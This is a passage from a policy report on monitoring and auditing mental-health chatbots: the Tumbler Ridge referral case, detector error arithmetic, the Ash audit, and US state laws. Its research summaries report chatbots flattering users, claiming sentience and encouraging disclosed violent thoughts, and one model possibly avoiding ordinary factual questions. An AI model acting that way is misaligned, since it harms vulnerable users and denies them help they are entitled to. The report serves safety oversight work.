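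OpenAI confirms that much. The Wall Street Journal also reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026). It is less certain who argued for what. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leadership refused because the threat wasn't "credible and imminent" (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also attributes the decision to management. OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

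In Tumbler Ridge, the detector worked and people read the conversations, so more sensitive detection would not have helped. In either version of events, there was no response between banning the account and calling the police. The complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges a similar gap between flags and action.

The ban may even have made it harder to watch the danger develop. According to the complaint, the shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI now tries to find and ban a user's other accounts, but a ban doesn't change the person's intentions, and someone shut out completely can still use another company's chatbot or none at all.

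OpenAI has since changed its rules. Within weeks of the shooting, it claimed that the new rules would have led it to refer the case to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). Its April 2026 policy allows a referral even if the user hasn't named a target, a means and a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town that month. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

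The office of Canada's AI minister said that by September OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call these steps sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, an average of more than two a day.

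That number can't show whether the new threshold is right, because the cases it counts could include every real danger or almost none. To judge the threshold, a reader would need to know how often police found a genuine threat and how many cases the reviewers considered and dropped. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. According to TecnoAndroid, it will cover the second half of 2026, with data and anonymised examples, and new editions will follow every six months.

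The June 2025 decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose that one in 1,000 accounts flagged for violent scenarios belongs to a future attacker, and that careful reviewers can rule out 900 of them without ruling out the attacker. If they referred the remaining 100 to the police, 99 of the people referred would never have attacked anyone. Many people would accept that to prevent eight deaths, but the 99 would include novelists and angry teenagers, and the reviewers can't tell in advance which account belongs to the attacker.

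A service can give its reviewers options besides a ban or a referral, such as setting a date to look at the account again or sending the case to an outside threat-assessment specialist without naming the user. If a manager rejects a reviewer's recommendation to make a referral, the manager should have to explain why in writing, and someone with no responsibility for the company's reputation should give a second opinion. New lawsuits accuse OpenAI's executives of putting its image ahead of safety (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Whether or not that is true, an independent second opinion would make such a claim much harder to sustain.

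### Sending the police to someone who is suicidal

Threats to others and threats of self-harm call for different responses. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, in order to respect users' privacy.

Sending police to check on a user carries other risks. An officer at the door can frighten or humiliate someone who only needed to talk, and a person in psychosis may react in a way that endangers them both. The visit also reveals to neighbours and family something the user had chosen to tell only a chatbot.

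Human review reduces the number of mistaken visits, but perhaps by less than an operator expects, because even good reviewers can't fully make up for a detector that raises many false alarms. Suppose the invented service's reviewers correctly confirm 90% of true flags and correctly dismiss 95% of false ones. From the 15,770 flags in the busier case, they would confirm about 828 people who are at risk and 743 who are not, so almost half of the confirmed cases would be mistakes. They would also dismiss 92 people who were at risk. If the detector had the better error rates, about 96% of the cases the same reviewers confirmed would be genuine.

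A reviewer's confirmation of a flag should be enough to message the user or offer a counsellor, but not to send the police. An operator could call emergency services only when a suicide attempt seems to be under way or about to start, the user can't be reached, and two clinicians agree. Where a mobile crisis team of mental-health workers exists, it is usually a better choice than the police.

Emergency services also need an address. British Columbia's complaint lists the information OpenAI had on the shooter's accounts: a name, an email address, IP addresses and a general location derived from the IP addresses. A general location may not identify the right town, let alone the right flat. If an operator intends to send help, its chatbot has to ask for the user's location while the user is still responding.

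### Lost privacy and hidden distress

Each time a false alarm is sent for human review, a stranger reads a private conversation for no benefit. With a false-alarm rate of 15% per conversation, someone who is never at risk and has one conversation a month would have an 86% chance of having at least one read within a year, if errors were independent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.84% (a specificity of 0.9916), the chance would be about 10%. In practice, errors cluster on the same users, so fewer people would be affected, but they would have far more of their conversations read.

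Sharma warns in the TechCentral.ie article that biases in the training data could lead monitoring tools to flag the expressions of minority groups disproportionately. An operator can look for this by comparing how often reviewers dismiss flags in different languages and dialects. If they dismiss 97% of flags in one dialect and 85% in another, the detector is probably less accurate in the first, though the reviewers could share its bias or add their own.

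Access rules can limit the harm to users' privacy. At Grow, only designated quality-assurance staff and the client's own therapist may read conversations. Reviewers can work without seeing the user's name until they decide to contact someone. The operator can also delete the record of a dismissed flag after a fixed time, as long as it keeps enough information to check the reviewer's decision.

People may write less honestly if they know a stranger might read their messages. The TechCentral.ie article raises the concern that continuous monitoring could discourage people from using chatbots for mental-health support because they fear their thoughts will reach the authorities. This is an expert concern rather than a measured effect, but such an effect would weaken every other safeguard.

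A rough calculation shows how much concealment an operator could accept. Let *a* be the share of flagged people at risk who get help without alerts, *b* the share who get it with them, and *h* the share of people at risk who stop disclosing because of the alerts. If those who stop disclosing get no help, alerts do more good than harm only when

*b*(1 − *h*) > *a*, or *h* < 1 − *a*/*b*.

If alerts raise the share who get help from 10% to 15%, they are worthwhile unless more than a third of people at risk go silent. If alerts raise it only to 11%, they stop being worthwhile once about 9% go silent. Weak alerts are hard to justify because their benefit can be lost if even a small share of people go silent out of fear.

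If an operator kept the monitoring quiet, users would still find out from the first news story about a police visit, and might then start hiding suicidal thoughts. Supporters of independent oversight bodies argue that users should at least know when a service monitors them and under what conditions it may share their data. Before the first conversation, an operator can explain in two sentences when a person might read it and whom that person might contact. The operator can then track how often users mention suicide. A sudden drop after the notice appears is more likely to mean that users are hiding suicidal thoughts than that they have recovered.

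Giving users some control should also help. Users who have chosen their own contact, and know that this person won't see the chat, have less reason to hide things than users who expect the police to come.

### Strain on the reviewers

The reviewers' work differs between the two ends of the workload table. In the busier case, each of 15 reviewers reads about 1,050 flags a month, of which about 61 come from people at risk. Because most flags are false alarms, the main danger is inattention. Planted cases can test for this, as they do for clinicians who approve replies. In the quieter case, each of five reviewers reads about 370 flags a month, 200 of them from people at risk. Few of these flags are boring, but reading 200 accounts of suicidal thinking a month, often alone at night, is likely to wear people down.

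A worn-down reviewer is a risk to users as well. Some reviewers become numb to protect themselves and start dismissing flags they would once have acted on. Others escalate every case because they can't bear to be wrong. The operator can use the decision records to spot both patterns by comparing each reviewer's dismissal rate with that of colleagues on the same shifts and with their own rate three months earlier.

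Operators can limit the number of severe cases per shift, alternate reviewing with other work and pay for regular sessions with a supervising clinician. Reviewers also need someone to call at any hour when a case is unclear, so that nobody has to make the hardest decisions alone. When the operator knows what happened after a review, it should tell the reviewer, who would otherwise hear only about outcomes bad enough to reach the news. If a reviewer dismissed a flag on someone who later died, the operator should first examine what the reviewer could see on screen and how many flags were waiting. Reviewers who expect to take the blame alone will escalate everything, which will harm users who weren't in danger.

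## Auditing conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations learn how many flags were false alarms, but not how many risky conversations the detector missed. In the first example of the invented service, the detector flags 900 risky conversations and misses 100, which are among the 94,150 conversations that nobody reads. If it missed 1,000 instead, the reviewers would see the same flags and make the same decisions.

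*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, for any search that selects some items and discards the rest, labels on the selected items can't rule out the possibility that every discarded item is relevant. An operator that wants to know its miss rate must therefore have people read unflagged conversations, as Grow Therapy's clinicians do.

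### Steps of an audit

1. Draw a random sample from all conversations, flagged or not.
2. Run a broader second screen, such as an LLM judge with a low threshold, over a much larger set to find conversations that the detector probably missed.
3. Give both sets to clinicians without telling them what the detector or the judge decided.
4. Have two clinicians read each conversation, and a third decide when they disagree.
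5. Correct the totals for the way the sample was drawn and for the judge's errors.
6. Repeat the audit with a fresh sample whenever the model, the detector or the mix of users changes.

Clinicians need to be blinded because someone who knows that the detector passed a conversation may read an ambiguous remark as harmless.

The sample has to be fresh because engineers will use the misses from one audit to improve the detector. The new version will probably catch those conversations, even if it still misses as many new users. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow auditors to use old labels to design a new version, but not to certify it.

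### 20,000 sessions with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* describes an audit of Ash by its maker, Slingshot AI, with two university researchers. The team drew 10,000 sessions at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge assessed each session four times for suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). In September, one positive result out of four was enough for a flag. This produced more flags than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the team required three.

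Psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash's model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
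| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two psychologists agreed on 97% of the sessions. All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts.

The paper reports the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged sessions. That denominator is too large because it includes 264 sessions in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they never read. The model failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or almost 4%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 11%.

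### The model covered for the detector

Operators usually add a classifier to catch the model's mistakes. This audit found 80 risky sessions that the classifier had missed, but the model had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

Even if all 456 of the classifier's catches were genuine, it missed 80 of 536 risky sessions, or 15%. The true share may be higher. In a separate random sample of 600 sessions, clinicians found risk in six, or 1%, which would mean about 200 risky sessions in the full 20,000. The classifier would then have missed at least 40% of them. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only six cases, but even a 15% miss rate would be a serious problem for a service that relied on its detector alone.

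One user's conversations show how the model could do better than the classifier. The user had explained a private code for thoughts of self-harm and later used only the code. The classifier found nothing explicit in those messages, but the model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

An operator that replaces its model or makes it warmer could therefore lose protection even if it doesn't change the detector, so it should repeat the audit afterward. The Ash study can't show how often the classifier made up for the model's failures, because clinicians didn't read the 456 sessions that the classifier flagged. Having them read a random 100 of those sessions would have given a first estimate.

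The audit counted a session as a success if the user received crisis resources, so a reply that gave a hotline number but agreed that the user was a burden would have passed. The measure can also be too harsh. In one of the three failures, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no hotline. In another, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone.

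Many people will decline the phone number a chatbot offers, so its replies after that matter too. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests these replies with scripted conversations on 17 chatbots from eight companies. Clinicians auditing real conversations could check whether the chatbot gave a phone number and also rate its replies after a refusal.

### Ash against general-purpose models

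The Slingshot team also ran four published tests on Ash's model and several general-purpose ones. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, Ash's model gave potentially harmful replies 6% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six other models. When the testers added a reason for asking that sounded innocent, the rate doubled to 12% for Ash's model and ranged from 31% to 76% for the others. On two of the four tests, nearly all the models scored close to 100%.

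Ash led overall, but DeepSeek V3 gave fewer harmful replies about substance use than Ash did. As in most benchmarks, the team tested the models without a system prompt, detector or banner.

Some of Ash's advantage may come from avoiding the subject. On the questions clinicians considered least risky, such as how many people die by suicide each year, Ash's model answered directly 5% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. The researchers accept that this could reflect either good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance. If it is avoidance, users with an ordinary question may go elsewhere.

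Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from it. They do report the three failures and explain why they changed the threshold, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check how the clinicians labelled them.

### No misses in 600 conversations

The study's broadest claim rests on the random sample of 600 sessions, which clinicians read without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Ash's model had given crisis resources in all six sessions that involved risk. If an audit finds no failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

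1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. For 600 conversations, this is 0.5%.

At the invented service, the 0.5% limit still allows for 500 missed conversations out of 100,000, which is half of all the risky ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that if 1% of items are relevant, a limit of 0.5% on missed items guarantees only that the search found at least half of them.

The other 594 sessions in the Ash sample contained no risk, so only six tested whether the system fails people in danger. With *n* = 6, the formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. A service that failed 10% of users at risk would have a 53% chance of showing no failures in such an audit.

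To show that the miss rate among people at risk is below 1%, an operator needs to review about 300 risky conversations and find no misses. The table shows how much reading this takes if the operator samples conversations at random, 1% of them are risky, and each takes five minutes to read.

| Risky conversations, no misses | Upper limit on miss rate | Random conversations to read | Hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
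| 6 | 39% | 600 | 50 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 | 830 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 | 2,500 |

A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The hours also double if two clinicians read every conversation.

Auditors need to sample small groups of users separately. *ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that an auditor may have to screen about 25,000 records to obtain 500 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If that group were teenagers and 1% of their conversations were risky, the 500 records would include only about five risky conversations. An operator that already knows its users' language or age group can skip this screening and sample each group directly, but it still needs 300 risky conversations from a group to show a 1% miss rate for that group.

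### Using a second screen to save reading time

A second screen lets clinicians spend more of their time on the conversations that are more likely to be missed cases. Suppose the invented service runs an LLM judge over its 94,150 unflagged conversations, and the judge finds 85 of the 100 missed cases but also flags 2% of the safe conversations. Clinicians then have 1,966 conversations to read, 85 of which are missed cases.

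The operator can't assume that the 92,184 conversations left by the judge are safe, so clinicians read a random 3,000 of them. If they find no missed cases, the 92,184 could still contain up to about 92. The detector would then have missed between 85 and 177 people and caught 900, which puts its sensitivity between about 84% and 91%. This takes about 410 hours of reading. Spending the same time on a purely random sample of unflagged conversations would find about five misses, consistent with a total of about 30 to 220.

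Pooling the 4,966 conversations from the two groups without weighting them would suggest that 1.7% of unflagged conversations contain a missed case, about 16 times the true rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a model's scores can divide the material into groups, but that a valid estimate requires sampling randomly within each group and weighting each result by the group's size.

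The judge's own count needs correcting as well. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, if a share θ of conversations is truly risky, the share *p* that the judge flags is

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The operator can solve this for θ. Ash's judge flagged 2.24% of the December sessions, and in the blinded sample it had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. The corrected figure is therefore about 1.4%, or 141 risky sessions instead of 224.

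*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting such figures without a confidence interval. In the Ash data, the judge's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.1% to 99.7%. Over that range, still assuming perfect sensitivity, the December total varies from 35 to 195. The lower end is implausible because clinicians confirmed 35 risky sessions among those the classifier had missed, so a total of 35 would mean that none of the 156 it caught were genuine. A more precise estimate would require a larger set of clinician labels.

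Clinicians can also miss risky conversations. If they recognise only 90% of them, the 0.5% limit rises to about 0.56%. The definition of risk they use may matter more than their mistakes. Ash's judge had instructions not to flag hopelessness or a feeling of being a burden unless the user linked it to death or absence. The woman's remark that her family would manage better without her is a borderline case under that rule. If the clinicians' definition excludes it, they will not count it as a miss.

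### What transcripts cannot show

Even a perfect reading of every transcript would miss what happened after the user closed the app. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. The accounts describe isolation, hospital admission and lost jobs. Four, all from relatives, partners or friends, describe a death by suicide.

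Other people may also notice changes that the user can't. Loss of insight, when someone no longer recognises that they are ill, was 38 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. This may be partly because relatives report the more severe cases. Still, a user who is sure that a chatbot has revealed a great truth won't complain, and may give it a high rating.

These accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to report harm, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Auditing for delusions would be harder than auditing for suicide risk, since the raters' chance-corrected agreement on whether an account described delusions was only 0.52.

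An audit can easily overlook someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, gets a cold answer and never returns, because the conversation is short and looks uneventful. The Ash audit excluded sessions with fewer than three messages, so it could have missed a user who wrote once, read the reply and gave up. An operator could look for such cases by separately sampling the last conversations of users who stopped using the service.

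Risk can also build up over many sessions, none of which looks alarming alone. Ash's judge received summaries of earlier sessions as background but was told to score only the current one. The median duration of chatbot use was 12 months among the reports to the Human Line Project that gave a duration. An audit could sample users instead of conversations and have clinicians read everything each selected user wrote in a month. This takes far longer per case, so the operator might do it for 50 users and keep the larger random sample for single conversations.

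Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the long chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about a fifth the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 user messages, so an audit limited to suicidal thoughts would have missed most of what went wrong.

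### Reporting incidents

Since later harm doesn't appear in transcripts, an operator needs a form where users, relatives, clinicians and crisis services can report it. The form should ask everyone about the same outcomes, because Morrin and colleagues couldn't assume an outcome was absent just because an account didn't mention it.

When a serious report arrives, the operator should preserve the conversations before they are automatically deleted. It should also record which versions of the model, system prompt and detector were running, along with the detector's scores and any reviewer's decisions. Staff can then work out whether the detector missed the danger, the model responded badly or nobody acted on a flag. If the detector missed it, they can search for similar unflagged conversations. The operator should investigate near misses, such as a dangerous reply that the user happened to ignore,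 in the same way.

Public incident records are still crude. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the OECD's AI incident monitor for harm in the United States involving chatbots and self-harm. It found eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The rise could reflect more harm, more users, more lawsuits or more attention from journalists, and the counts don't show how much each contributed. They also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they don't include the number of people who used a chatbot without coming to harm.

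Health records are another source that doesn't depend on the companies. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. Case notes can include people who would never fill in a company's form, but only if they see a psychiatrist who asks about chatbots and writes down the answer.

### Access for outside researchers

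Moore and colleagues had to collect chat logs without the companies' help. Some participants uploaded their logs through a survey, and others gave them to the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details. This method gives researchers complete histories with the users' consent. But it recruits people who already believe they were harmed, so researchers can't use the logs to estimate a miss rate. The logs also include few of the unremarkable conversations needed to test a detector for false alarms. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on adverse events and borderline cases with independent researchers.

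Public bodies are also gathering evidence. According to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), in 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots' harms to children, and in July 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began studying young people's use of chatbots.

An operator can let outsiders check its users' conversations without publishing them. It could invite independent clinicians to read transcripts on its own secure computers, with names removed and copying disabled. The outsiders should draw the random sample themselves, because an operator that picks the conversations can leave out the worst ones. They also need the detector's scores, the reviewers' decisions and a written right to publish the miss rate, whatever it turns out to be.

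Consent is harder to arrange. An audit that includes only users who opt in, as the Ash study did, may leave out those who trust the service least. Including everyone means that strangers will read the private conversations of people who never agreed to it. An operator could ask for consent when people sign up and report what share refused. It could also compare the detector's flag rates for those who agreed and those who refused, without anyone reading the second group's conversations. If the rates differ widely, the audit's miss rate may not apply to the people who refused.

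## What laws and regulators require

Operators can mostly decide whether to audit unflagged conversations, but US states require several other safeguards by law. By late August 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and laws already enacted in 15. State laws take two main approaches. Therapy laws control who may offer mental-health treatment and what AI may do in it, and they contain most of the requirements for human review. Companion laws cover chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user, and require a response to suicidal thoughts and a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

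### Illinois, clause by clause

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 2025, bars any person or company from offering or advertising therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The Act defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover much of what wellness apps do.

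Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, such as billing and appointments, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes or finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for what it produces. If a therapist records or transcribes a session for this purpose, the client must first receive a written explanation of what the AI is for and agree to its use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

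The Act then lists four things that a licensed professional may not let AI do.

| Forbidden | What it means for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Make independent therapeutic decisions | It can't decide to change a client's treatment |
| Interact directly with clients in any therapeutic communication | It can't offer a client coping strategies or empathy, even between sessions |
| Generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval | It can draft a plan, but the professional has to approve it |
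| Detect emotions or mental states | It may not be allowed to screen messages for suicidal thoughts |

The Act provides for human review only in its clause on recommendations and treatment plans. A therapist who approved every chatbot reply might still break the law, because the Act limits AI to tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication.

The clause on mental states is a problem for safety because the Act doesn't define the term and makes no exception for suicide risk. On a literal reading, a therapist could break the law by adding a risk detector to a client tool. The state's licensing department or a court might read the clause more narrowly, but an operator shouldn't assume so without asking.

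The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. A chatbot can use only the last of these exemptions, since the Act reserves religious counselling for clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support for people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

The definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses but not physicians, so the four prohibitions don't apply to psychiatrists. But read literally, the general ban would then stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which the legislature can hardly have intended. A clinic run by psychiatrists would be unwise to treat this gap as permission to ignore the prohibitions. The department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

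### Nevada forbids what Utah allows on conditions

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which has applied in full since 1 July 2025, prohibits companies from supplying AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental-health care if a person provided it. Companies also may not claim, or program a chatbot to claim, that the chatbot can provide such care or is a therapist, counsellor or doctor.

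Nevada's mental-health providers, including psychiatrists, may use AI only for administrative tasks. They must independently check the accuracy of anything it produces for billing or organising session notes. Nevada's law has no equivalent of Illinois's clause on treatment plans, so a therapist there has no clear legal basis for using a plan drafted by AI.

Whether a chatbot is covered depends largely on the words "specifically programmed". They include a chatbot with a psychologist's instructions for treating anxiety, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that people use to treat their anxiety, provided its maker doesn't advertise it as care.

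Utah permits mental-health chatbots but regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks. Suppliers can't sell users' messages or health information, or use the messages to choose which products to advertise. They may share health information in a few cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot.

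A separate section, Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots*, gives suppliers a defence against certain charges of unlawful or unprofessional conduct. To use it, a supplier must file a written policy with the state and have complied with all of it at the time of the alleged violation. The policy has to describe how the supplier

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot
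- tests it before release and regularly afterwards
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- lets users report harmful conversations
- arranges regular, objective reviews, which may be internal or external audits.

This is close to the on-the-loop arrangement described earlier in this report. No clinician has to approve a reply, and the section doesn't require the real-time response to come from a person. Because the defence requires a supplier to have complied with its whole policy, suppliers have a reason to promise less. A supplier that files a policy of having a clinician call within ten minutes could lose the defence if the clinician is ill one night, while one that promised only a banner would keep it.

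The testing standard is much more demanding, because tests must ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. *Red flags in a mental-health chatbot* (Moen, 2026), a checklist from an app maker, cites a Stanford study in which 16 human therapists answered appropriately 93% of the time and commercial therapy bots around 50%. A bot that scored around 50% would fail the standard, and even a score of 93% wouldn't clearly pass, since the study's tests don't measure what happens over months of conversation.

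| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company offer an AI therapist? | No | No | Yes, on conditions |
| What must a professional do? | Approve AI-drafted recommendations and plans | Check AI output for billing and session notes | Take part in development and review, if the supplier wants the defence |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 for companies; professional discipline for providers | $2,500 |

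### Therapy laws from 2026

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists new laws on AI in therapy in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. All are in force as of December 2026 except Rhode Island's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will bar licensed providers from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans.

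The five laws restrict different things. Colorado's prohibits AI from providing therapy independently but lets professionals use it for administration, according to DHInsights. Tennessee's prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental-health professional. Each violation carries a $5,000 civil penalty and can also lead to private lawsuits, according to *6 states regulating AI in mental health* from Becker's Behavioral Health. Nebraska's prohibits conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental-health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

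A law that limits what an app can claim is easy to enforce because an official can read the app's store page. But it does little to protect someone in a long conversation with a chatbot that never claimed to be a therapist.

California nearly joined the stricter group. The July version of its bill SB 903 would have prohibited AI psychotherapy that didn't meet the bill's conditions and barred companies from advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill passed its final votes 74 to 1 and 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). A 2025 state law, AB 489, still bars AI from implying that its output comes from a licensed professional (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*).

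### Crisis protocols in New York and California

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, 2025). The official text prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The protocol must refer the user to a crisis service.

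The rest of the law is in AGORA's unofficial copy, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). A companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The operator has to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year without a protocol.

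California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, even if the company did not design them for that. The operator must maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol on its website.

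Neither New York nor California requires a person to read a flagged conversation or sets an acceptable miss rate. Under New York's "reasonable efforts" wording, an operator with a decent detector probably complies even if it misses some people. California's law has no such phrase, so a protocol that works most of the time might be enough, or each missed referral might be a violation. Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If the invented service's detector missed 100 people a month, and all of them could show an injury, the operator could be liable for at least $100,000 a month under the second reading.

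### Children, audits and annual reports

SB 243 gives operators additional duties toward users they know are minors. Operators must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Because these duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor, an operator that never checks ages has fewer of them.

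A three-hour interval is also so long that Character.AI's average user, at 120 minutes a day, would never see the reminder. Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington have chosen hourly notices for minors, according to Gluck and Fryc. For a 17-year-old in the woman's position, an hourly notice would appear at about the time she says her family would manage better without her. An operator should send the notice a few minutes early or combine it with the crisis message, since the law may not allow it to be sent late.

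Washington's and Oregon's companion laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and let individuals sue, with damages of $1,000 per violation in Oregon, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as a next generation of rules because they extend to design and to features that keep people engaged. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon will require operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, and that Washington will require protocols for eating disorders as well as suicide. The eating-disorder requirement addresses a real weakness, since all six models in Mpathic's tests did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. Washington's law is the only enacted one that Gluck and Fryc mark as covering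 sycophancy.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Operators of companion chatbots will have to assess risks and, in some cases, notify parents if their child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require independent child-safety audits. Auditors' findings will go to the state attorney general, who will also oversee a system for reporting incidents, according to a press release from the California Senate. Ordinary California statutes take effect no earlier than 1 January of the following year, so these duties should not apply before 1 January 2027.

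A published version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* defines the audit as an independent assessment of the controls, processes and systems needed to comply. An auditor could, without reading any unflagged conversations, confirm that the detector runs, the banner appears and staff follow the protocol. An operator that wants to know its detector's miss rate should therefore also have the auditor review a random sample of conversations.

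SB 243's annual reports have a similar weakness. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have. If the invented service used the first detector described and showed a banner for every flag, its operator would report 70,200 referrals a year. Only 10,800 of them would concern conversations with a real risk, and the report would leave out the 1,200 risky conversations that the detector missed. With the more accurate detector, the operator would report about 22,000 referrals, which the public might see as less help for suicidal users.

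The statute also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. The reports would be far more useful if operators had to report the sensitivity and specificity of their methods, and the size of the clinician-labelled sample used to measure them.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also doesn't apply device rules to low-risk products that make only general wellness claims. An app that offers to treat depression is therefore subject to device rules, but one that offers to help people unwind after work may not be.

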